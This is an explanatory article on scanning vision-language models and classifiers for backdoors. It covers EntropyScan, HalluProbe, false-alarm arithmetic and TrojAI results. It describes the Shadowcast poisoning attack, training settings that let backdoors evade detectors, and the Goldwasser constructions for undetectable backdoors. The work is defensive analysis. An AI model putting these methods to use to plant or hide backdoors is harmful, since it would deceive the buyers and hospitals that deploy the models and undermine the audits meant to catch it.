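The original Shadowcast attack alters only training images, so it isn't really a backdoor attack in the sense used here, although Ge and colleagues describe its faint image changes as triggers. The attacker slightly alters photographs of Joe Biden so that the vision encoder gives them nearly the same vectors as photographs of Donald Trump. Each altered photograph keeps a truthful caption about Biden. During fine-tuning, the model learns to connect Trump-like vectors with text about Biden, and afterwards it misidentifies unaltered photographs of Trump. With 50 poisoned examples, about 1.4% of the data, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

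The attacker doesn't need to add anything to the input to activate this behavior, although one could call Trump's face the trigger. A buyer who tested the model on photographs of Trump would find the problem without a scan. The persuasion version likewise makes the model praise ordinary pictures of junk food as healthy.

The Shadowcast results suggest that EntropyScan can detect a persuasive target without prior knowledge of it, which no method based on trigger inversion has done. But they are weak evidence about hidden triggers. If they are excluded, EntropyScan detects both remaining attacks every time, and activation clustering does the same for one of them.

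### Backdoor or unusual fine-tuning

EntropyScan measures a model's distance from the official release, and all fine-tuning creates some distance. However, the scan flagged none of the 96 clean models, which had also been fine-tuned, so it does more than detect fine-tuning.

However, the controls were trained very much like the backdoored models, with the same number of training passes, batch size and LoRA method, whereas a seller might train for much longer or update all the weights. Like AMDET's controls, they also don't cover a specialised field such as X-rays. When Ge and colleagues swapped the photographs used for scanning, the AUC stayed between 0.879 and 0.910, but all three collections contained everyday scenes.

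The poisoning rates raise another doubt. They go down to 0.01%, and since the Shadowcast test started at 0.14%, the lowest rates presumably belong to ImgTrojan or VL-Trojan. Those training sets had 9,198 and 23,084 examples, so 0.01% is about one or two examples. EntropyScan detected all of these models. It's hard to see how one or two poisoned examples could shift a model's attention on unrelated photographs more than thousands of ordinary ones did. Perhaps they can, but the scan may instead have picked up some other difference between the poisoned and clean training sets.

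To help settle this, researchers could replace the poisoned examples with the same number of odd but harmless ones, such as watermarked pictures with correct captions, and check whether the scan still flags the model.

### Why the reference has to match

EntropyScan depends on the official model more than most other scans do, because an entropy value can't be interpreted without a reference. The normal range varies with the number of image tokens, the vision encoder and the language model. The reference therefore has to be the exact release that the seller started from. If the seller started from a different version, or from one that somebody else had already fine-tuned, the scan also measures that difference. If the release itself contains the backdoor, comparing the suspect with the reference won't reveal it, because both models have it.

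The best reference for an X-ray model would be another X-ray model that the hospital trusts. Few hospitals have one, but a hospital could make a rough substitute by fine-tuning the official release on public X-rays. Running EntropyScan on the substitute would show how much fine-tuning on X-rays changes the score when there is no backdoor. If the substitute's score reaches the 0.8 threshold, that threshold can't be used to tell backdoored X-ray models from clean ones.

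The choice of layer also limits what the scan can detect. Ge and colleagues use the first layer because it gave the clearest signal in 80 of their 96 backdoored models, and the signal faded quickly in deeper layers. First-layer attention depends only on the input tokens and that layer's weights, so a buyer should first compare the weights with the official release, as with the vision encoder. If the encoder, the connector, the word embeddings and the language model's first layer all match, both models start each answer with identical attention in that layer. A "clean" verdict then provides almost no information about the later layers.

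### Looking for one word that keeps coming back

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent scan that needs no reference model. It builds on the observation that poisoned training examples repeat the target word, which makes the model more likely to write that word in general. A clear image overrides this tendency, so HalluProbe makes the image hard to see.

It adds so much noise to a clean photograph that a person can make out little more than outlines. At every step of the description, it calculates the model's score for each possible next token twice, once with the noisy image $V'$ and once with the original $V$. It then combines them:

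$$\ell(w)=2\,\ell(w\mid V')-\ell(w\mid V)$$

Suppose the photograph shows a skier. With the clear image, "skier" scores 8 and "dog" scores 3. With the noisy one, "skier" drops to 6 and "dog" rises to 5. The combined scores are 4 for "skier" and 7 for "dog", so the model writes "dog". One of the paper's backdoored models did describe a skier in mid-air as a dog on skis, and a tennis player as a dog holding a racket.

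Every model hallucinates under these conditions. HalluProbe therefore generates a second description of each photograph, using an existing technique that suppresses hallucination, and keeps only the words that appear in the first description but not in the second. It pools these words over 100 photographs. They should vary from photograph to photograph if the model is clean, but the target should recur if it is backdoored. The score is the most frequent word's share of the pool minus the second most frequent word's share, and HalluProbe flags a model that scores above 0.023. If "dog" made up 5% of the pooled words and the next word 1.5%, the score would be 0.035.

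Guo and colleagues tested the scan against six attacks on three newer models, InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL. It detected 405 of 432 backdoored models, or about 94%. They used 24 clean controls for each architecture, consisting of the official release and fine-tuned variants, and the scan wrongly flagged one or two of each 24. If the same controls served for all six attacks, as the identical counts suggest, it wrongly flagged five of 72 clean models, or about 7%. They had set the threshold on a separate group of LLaVA-NeXT models with a single type of backdoor. The scan worked nearly as well on the other two architectures, which is encouraging for a buyer who can't calibrate it.

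HalluProbe detects concept swaps, such as writing "dog" for a person, which BAIT can't detect. All its tests used such swaps. The scan also handled five other pairs of words, including "truck" for a car. When a model had three target words, one of them still stood out. Jailbreaks and persuasion would be much harder to detect, since their answers need not share any particular word. The method also relies on a change in the language model's tendencies, so it would probably miss a backdoor confined to the vision encoder. Guo and colleagues didn't use EntropyScan as a baseline, so the two scans' results come from different models and attacks.

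Stock vocabulary could cause false alarms here, as stock phrases could with BAIT. A model fine-tuned on chest X-rays may default to "effusion" whenever it can't process the image properly, even if nobody has tampered with the model.

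## Judging a positive or negative result

When a scan flags a model, the probability that the model has a backdoor depends on how often the scan flags backdoored models, how often it flags clean ones, and how common backdoors are. Researchers can measure the first two in the laboratory, but nobody knows how common backdoors are on public model hubs. The examples below therefore assume that one model in 100 has a backdoor.

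### Counting real and false alarms

AMDET had a precision of 87.3% and a recall of 91.7% when Wang and colleagues tested it on CLIP text encoders. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders, those percentages are consistent with 275 detections among 300 backdoored encoders and 40 false alarms among 300 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of about 13%.

If a hub had 10,000 such encoders and 100 of them were backdoored, AMDET would flag about 92 of the 100. It would also flag 13.3% of the 9,900 clean ones, or about 1,320. Only about 1 in 15 of the 1,412 flagged encoders would have a backdoor. Most alarms would be false even though AMDET's error rates are the same as in the laboratory, because the hub has 99 clean encoders for every backdoored one.

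In symbols, let $\pi$ be the share of models with a backdoor, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The share of positive results that are real is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

A positive result is still informative, because it raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 6.5%. But a buyer who rejected every flagged encoder would turn away about 14 clean ones for each backdoored one. AMDET's ablation results look worse, because their precision of 75.65% and recall of 97.33% imply a false-alarm rate of 31% if half the encoders were clean. At that rate, and with the same 1% starting probability, only about 1 positive in 33 would be real.

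Ge and colleagues had no false alarms when they ran EntropyScan on 96 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the chance of all 96 models passing would be $0.97^{96}$, or about 5%. When a scan has no false alarms, dividing 3 by the number of clean models tested approximates this upper limit. For SEER, which had no false alarms on 50 clean models, the limit is 6%.

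The table shows the share of positive results that would be real at these false-alarm rates.

| Scan | False-alarm rate | 1 model in 100 backdoored | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMDET on CLIP | 13% (measured) | 6.5% | 43% | 87% |
| SEER | 6% (upper limit) | 13% | 63% | 94% |
| EntropyScan | 3% (upper limit) | 25% | 78% | 97% |

The figures for SEER and EntropyScan are pessimistic, since their true false-alarm rates could be far lower. If EntropyScan's rate were 0.1%, about 91% of its positives would be real even if only one model in 100 had a backdoor. The tests were too small to show such a low rate. To show that at least half of the positives are real at that prevalence, researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a single false alarm.

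### Following up a positive result

A flagged model is worth testing further before the buyer rejects it. If the scan returned a trigger, the buyer can add it to a few hundred clean inputs that the search never used, then count how often the suspected output appears with and without it. A trigger that works only on the inputs used in the search is weak evidence that the model has a backdoor. EntropyScan and HalluProbe don't return a trigger, so after a positive result from either, the buyer would first have to run an inversion search to find one.

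To tell a planted trigger from a natural one, the buyer should repeat the whole search on the clean reference model, with the same settings and number of attempts, because both kinds of trigger can succeed on fresh inputs. Giving the reference fewer attempts would make it look cleaner than it is.

The next step is to compare the sizes of the triggers. Suppose the buyer has fine-tuned the official release on 19 harmless datasets, and a smaller stamp works on the suspect than on any of those 19 models. If the suspect were another clean fine-tune, the chance of this would be 1 in 20, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Even if the test caught every backdoor, this result alone would leave the probability of a backdoor at about 1 in 6. A stamp a tenth the size of the next smallest would be much stronger evidence than one slightly smaller.

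The buyer should also compare the outputs of the suspect and reference models. If both are easy to push towards the same word, the weakness probably comes from their shared original training. If only the suspect model is, the buyer should ask whether the seller's clean training data could explain it. Training on radiology reports, for example, could make a model favour a stock phrase from them.

The buyer can also repeat the search from other starting points. If the model has a planted backdoor, the searches should tend to reach the same output, whereas InverTune's answer changed between runs on the one clean CLIP model that Sun and colleagues tried. Neither result is conclusive, because a strong natural trigger may also turn up repeatedly, and the search can get stuck several times on a model that has a backdoor.

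A second scan of a different kind can provide much stronger evidence. AMDET flags backdoored CLIP encoders about seven times as often as clean ones, so a positive result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about seven. If another scan had the same error rates but its errors were independent of AMDET's, two positives would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 32%. Running AMDET twice wouldn't have this effect, because the same natural trigger could cause both alarms.

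Even a natural trigger may be a reason to reject a model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that models can learn false shortcuts by themselves, such as always associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit them. A hospital may not want a model whose diagnosis changes when someone adds a small sticker, even if nobody planted that behaviour. But the official release could have the same weakness, so switching to it might not help.

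### Thresholds on unfamiliar models

All these calculations assume that a scan has the same error rates on the buyer's model as on the researchers' models. AMDET's results show that this assumption can be wrong. With the same cut-offs, the scan gave false alarms on CLIP but none on SigLIP, where it missed more backdoors. A buyer with a different type of encoder can't know which pattern to expect.

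There is some evidence that a threshold can carry over within a model family. Ge and colleagues ran EntropyScan on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of a model and got AUCs of 0.879 and 0.871, both above the cut-off of 0.8.

Attention entropy may not reveal backdoors in every kind of model. Lyu measured the average attention entropy of text models on clean inputs and found about the same values in clean and backdoored models, even for attacks that deliberately strengthen attention to the trigger. This doesn't contradict EntropyScan's result, because EntropyScan uses only attention to image tokens in one layer, whereas Lyu averaged over all attention heads.

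The most direct evidence on transfer comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues describe. Research teams submitted detectors as software packages, and the standards institute NIST ran them on hidden models, using machines without internet access. Each round had its own collection of models. NIST also tested detectors built for each of three image-classifier rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two.

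One team's detector for the December round did well only on that round's models, and another team's February detector did well only on February's. A third team's detectors transferred better with each round, and some of its February submissions also did well on the August models. This suggests that experience with more varied models helps, although all three rounds involved the same task.

NIST scored these tests by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. A detector could therefore score badly because its probabilities were off, even if it still ranked backdoored models above clean ones. The score alone doesn't show whether a detector needs a different threshold or can no longer tell backdoored models from clean ones.

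Scanning a few clean fine-tunes of the official release, as suggested for EntropyScan, would quickly reveal a threshold that causes many false alarms, but it can't show that the false-alarm rate is very low. Even if 20 clean fine-tunes all passed, the true rate could still be about 14%.

### The lack of a public test collection

TrojAI's hidden test models also make it harder for teams to overestimate their detectors. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from one team did very well on the public training models but poorly on the hidden ones. A team that tested only on its own models might have missed this gap.

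As of October 2026, there seems to be no comparable test for generative vision-language models. TrojAI's rounds covered image classifiers, object detectors, several kinds of text model, game-playing agents, cybersecurity tools and, from 2024, large language models, but apparently not models that take images as input and generate text. Ge and colleagues trained their own models because they found no public dataset for this purpose. TrojVQA is public, but its models choose from a list of answers. The models that *BackdoorVLM* promises to release would help, but testing for false alarms also requires many clean models with varied fine-tuning.

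Results from TrojAI's other rounds can't fill the gap either. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works for one type of AI often fails for another, and that the teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods. Weight analysis worked best on smaller models and was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach overall, but it required a lot of computation.

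### Backdoors trained more or less intensively

How an attacker trains the backdoor can change a detector's result, even on a familiar architecture. The clearest evidence is from 2024, when Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on text classifiers built from RoBERTa-base, a small language model. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a trigger. The third, Meta Classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights.

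On a standard set of 140 models from TrojAI, the three detectors caught 81%, 69% and 69% of the backdoored models. Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors at three training intensities:

| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | once the ASR reached 70% |
| aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes |
| conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | once the ASR reached 70% |

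The experiments used two datasets and three types of trigger: a rare word, a whole sentence and an unusual sentence structure. With three detectors, this gave 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. In the worst case, the Meta Classifier's detection rate on a hate-speech dataset fell from 100% to 0%.

The attacker loses little by training aggressively or conservatively instead of moderately. Accuracy on clean text stayed within two percentage points of the accuracy after moderate training. The attack success rate was 75% to 100% after aggressive training and 74% to 91% after conservative training.

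The two approaches defeat a trigger search in different ways. A conservatively trained model responds to the trigger less confidently. In one example, the loss at the real trigger was around 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so even a search that found the trigger probably wouldn't recognise it. An aggressively trained model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar inputs, so the gradient provides almost no guidance until the search is already very close. Aggressive training also changes the weights so much that the model no longer resembles the backdoored models the Meta Classifier learned from.

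This study is old and covered only small text classifiers. No later study appears to have repeated the full comparison on vision-language models, but two have tested parts of it. Ge and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, one of the three settings, but trained every model for two passes, so their results don't cover the aggressive case. Wang and colleagues varied the formula used to pull triggered prompts towards the target, and AMDET still detected 93% to 97% of the backdoors. That is reassuring, but the number of passes and the learning rate could matter more than the formula.

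### What a negative result leaves open

In the example of 10,000 encoders, about 8,588 would pass AMDET's scan, and 8 of those would have a backdoor. A negative result would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000 if all the backdoors on the hub were of the kind used in AMDET's tests. If half were of a kind that AMDET never detects, 54 backdoored encoders would pass, and the probability after a negative result would be about 1 in 160.

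Some backdoors are in a part of the model that the scan doesn't examine. For example, a scan of LLaVA's vision encoder doesn't test its language model. A backdoor may also be in the model's architecture instead of its weights. Reese and colleagues describe architecture backdoors, in which the attacker changes a component such as an activation function or a pooling layer (a step that condenses several values into one). A comparison of weights could miss this. If the seller hasn't disclosed any change to the architecture, the buyer can avoid the problem by loading the weights into the official release's code.

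Other backdoors have triggers of a kind that the scan doesn't search for. DECREE looks for a patch, and AMDET looks for a fixed string that overrides the whole prompt. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a red car or a person wearing glasses. The attacker mislabels some training images that show the feature but doesn't alter the images themselves, so there is no stamp to reconstruct. A search might still find a patch that affects the model the way glasses do, but it isn't guaranteed to.

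The target may also be outside the vocabulary searched. SEER ranks single vocabulary entries, and InverTune chooses from 1,000 labels. BAIT can recover whole sentences, but not a tendency to favour one drug when the wording keeps changing. A negative result is therefore useful only when reported with the part of the model scanned and the triggers and targets searched for. The evidence can support a claim such as "No patch trigger found in the vision encoder".

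### Backdoors that no efficient scan can find

Better scans could close some of these gaps, but not all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proofs apply to classifiers with two possible answers and rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that are widely believed but unproven.

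The paper's first construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a component that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer. In its example of a bank's loan classifier, the signature could be hidden in the least significant digits of the amount requested.

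Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find an input that activates this backdoor, even with all the weights, because trigger inversion would require forging a signature. But the construction doesn't hide the component that checks signatures, so a buyer who compares the model's structure with the official release might notice it.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that answers according to the sign of

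$$\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

Honest training draws the numbers in each $g_i$ at random and learns only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern. Because of that pattern, there is a secret vector $k$ for which every $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign:

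$$\cos\big(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)\big)=-\cos(2\pi t)$$

The sum therefore changes sign, which flips the answer. Finding the pattern would require solving a lattice problem, a type of mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a different assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

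None of this shows that backdoors in ordinary fine-tuned models are undetectable. The second construction depends on random first-layer weights that are never trained. A fine-tuned LLaVA starts from public weights, has many layers, and its weights change throughout training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They also think that backdoors planted through poisoned data, the usual method in tests of these scans, would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectability.

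The theorem rules out an efficient scan that works on every classifier and guarantees that any model it passes is clean. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also look at ways to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Further fine-tuning isn't reliable, because they show that adding one layer can make any network immune to gradient descent, so that training leaves its weights unchanged. Averaging the model's outputs over many slightly noisy copies of each input can work, but only if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes, so an attacker who knows the noise level can get around it with a larger trigger.
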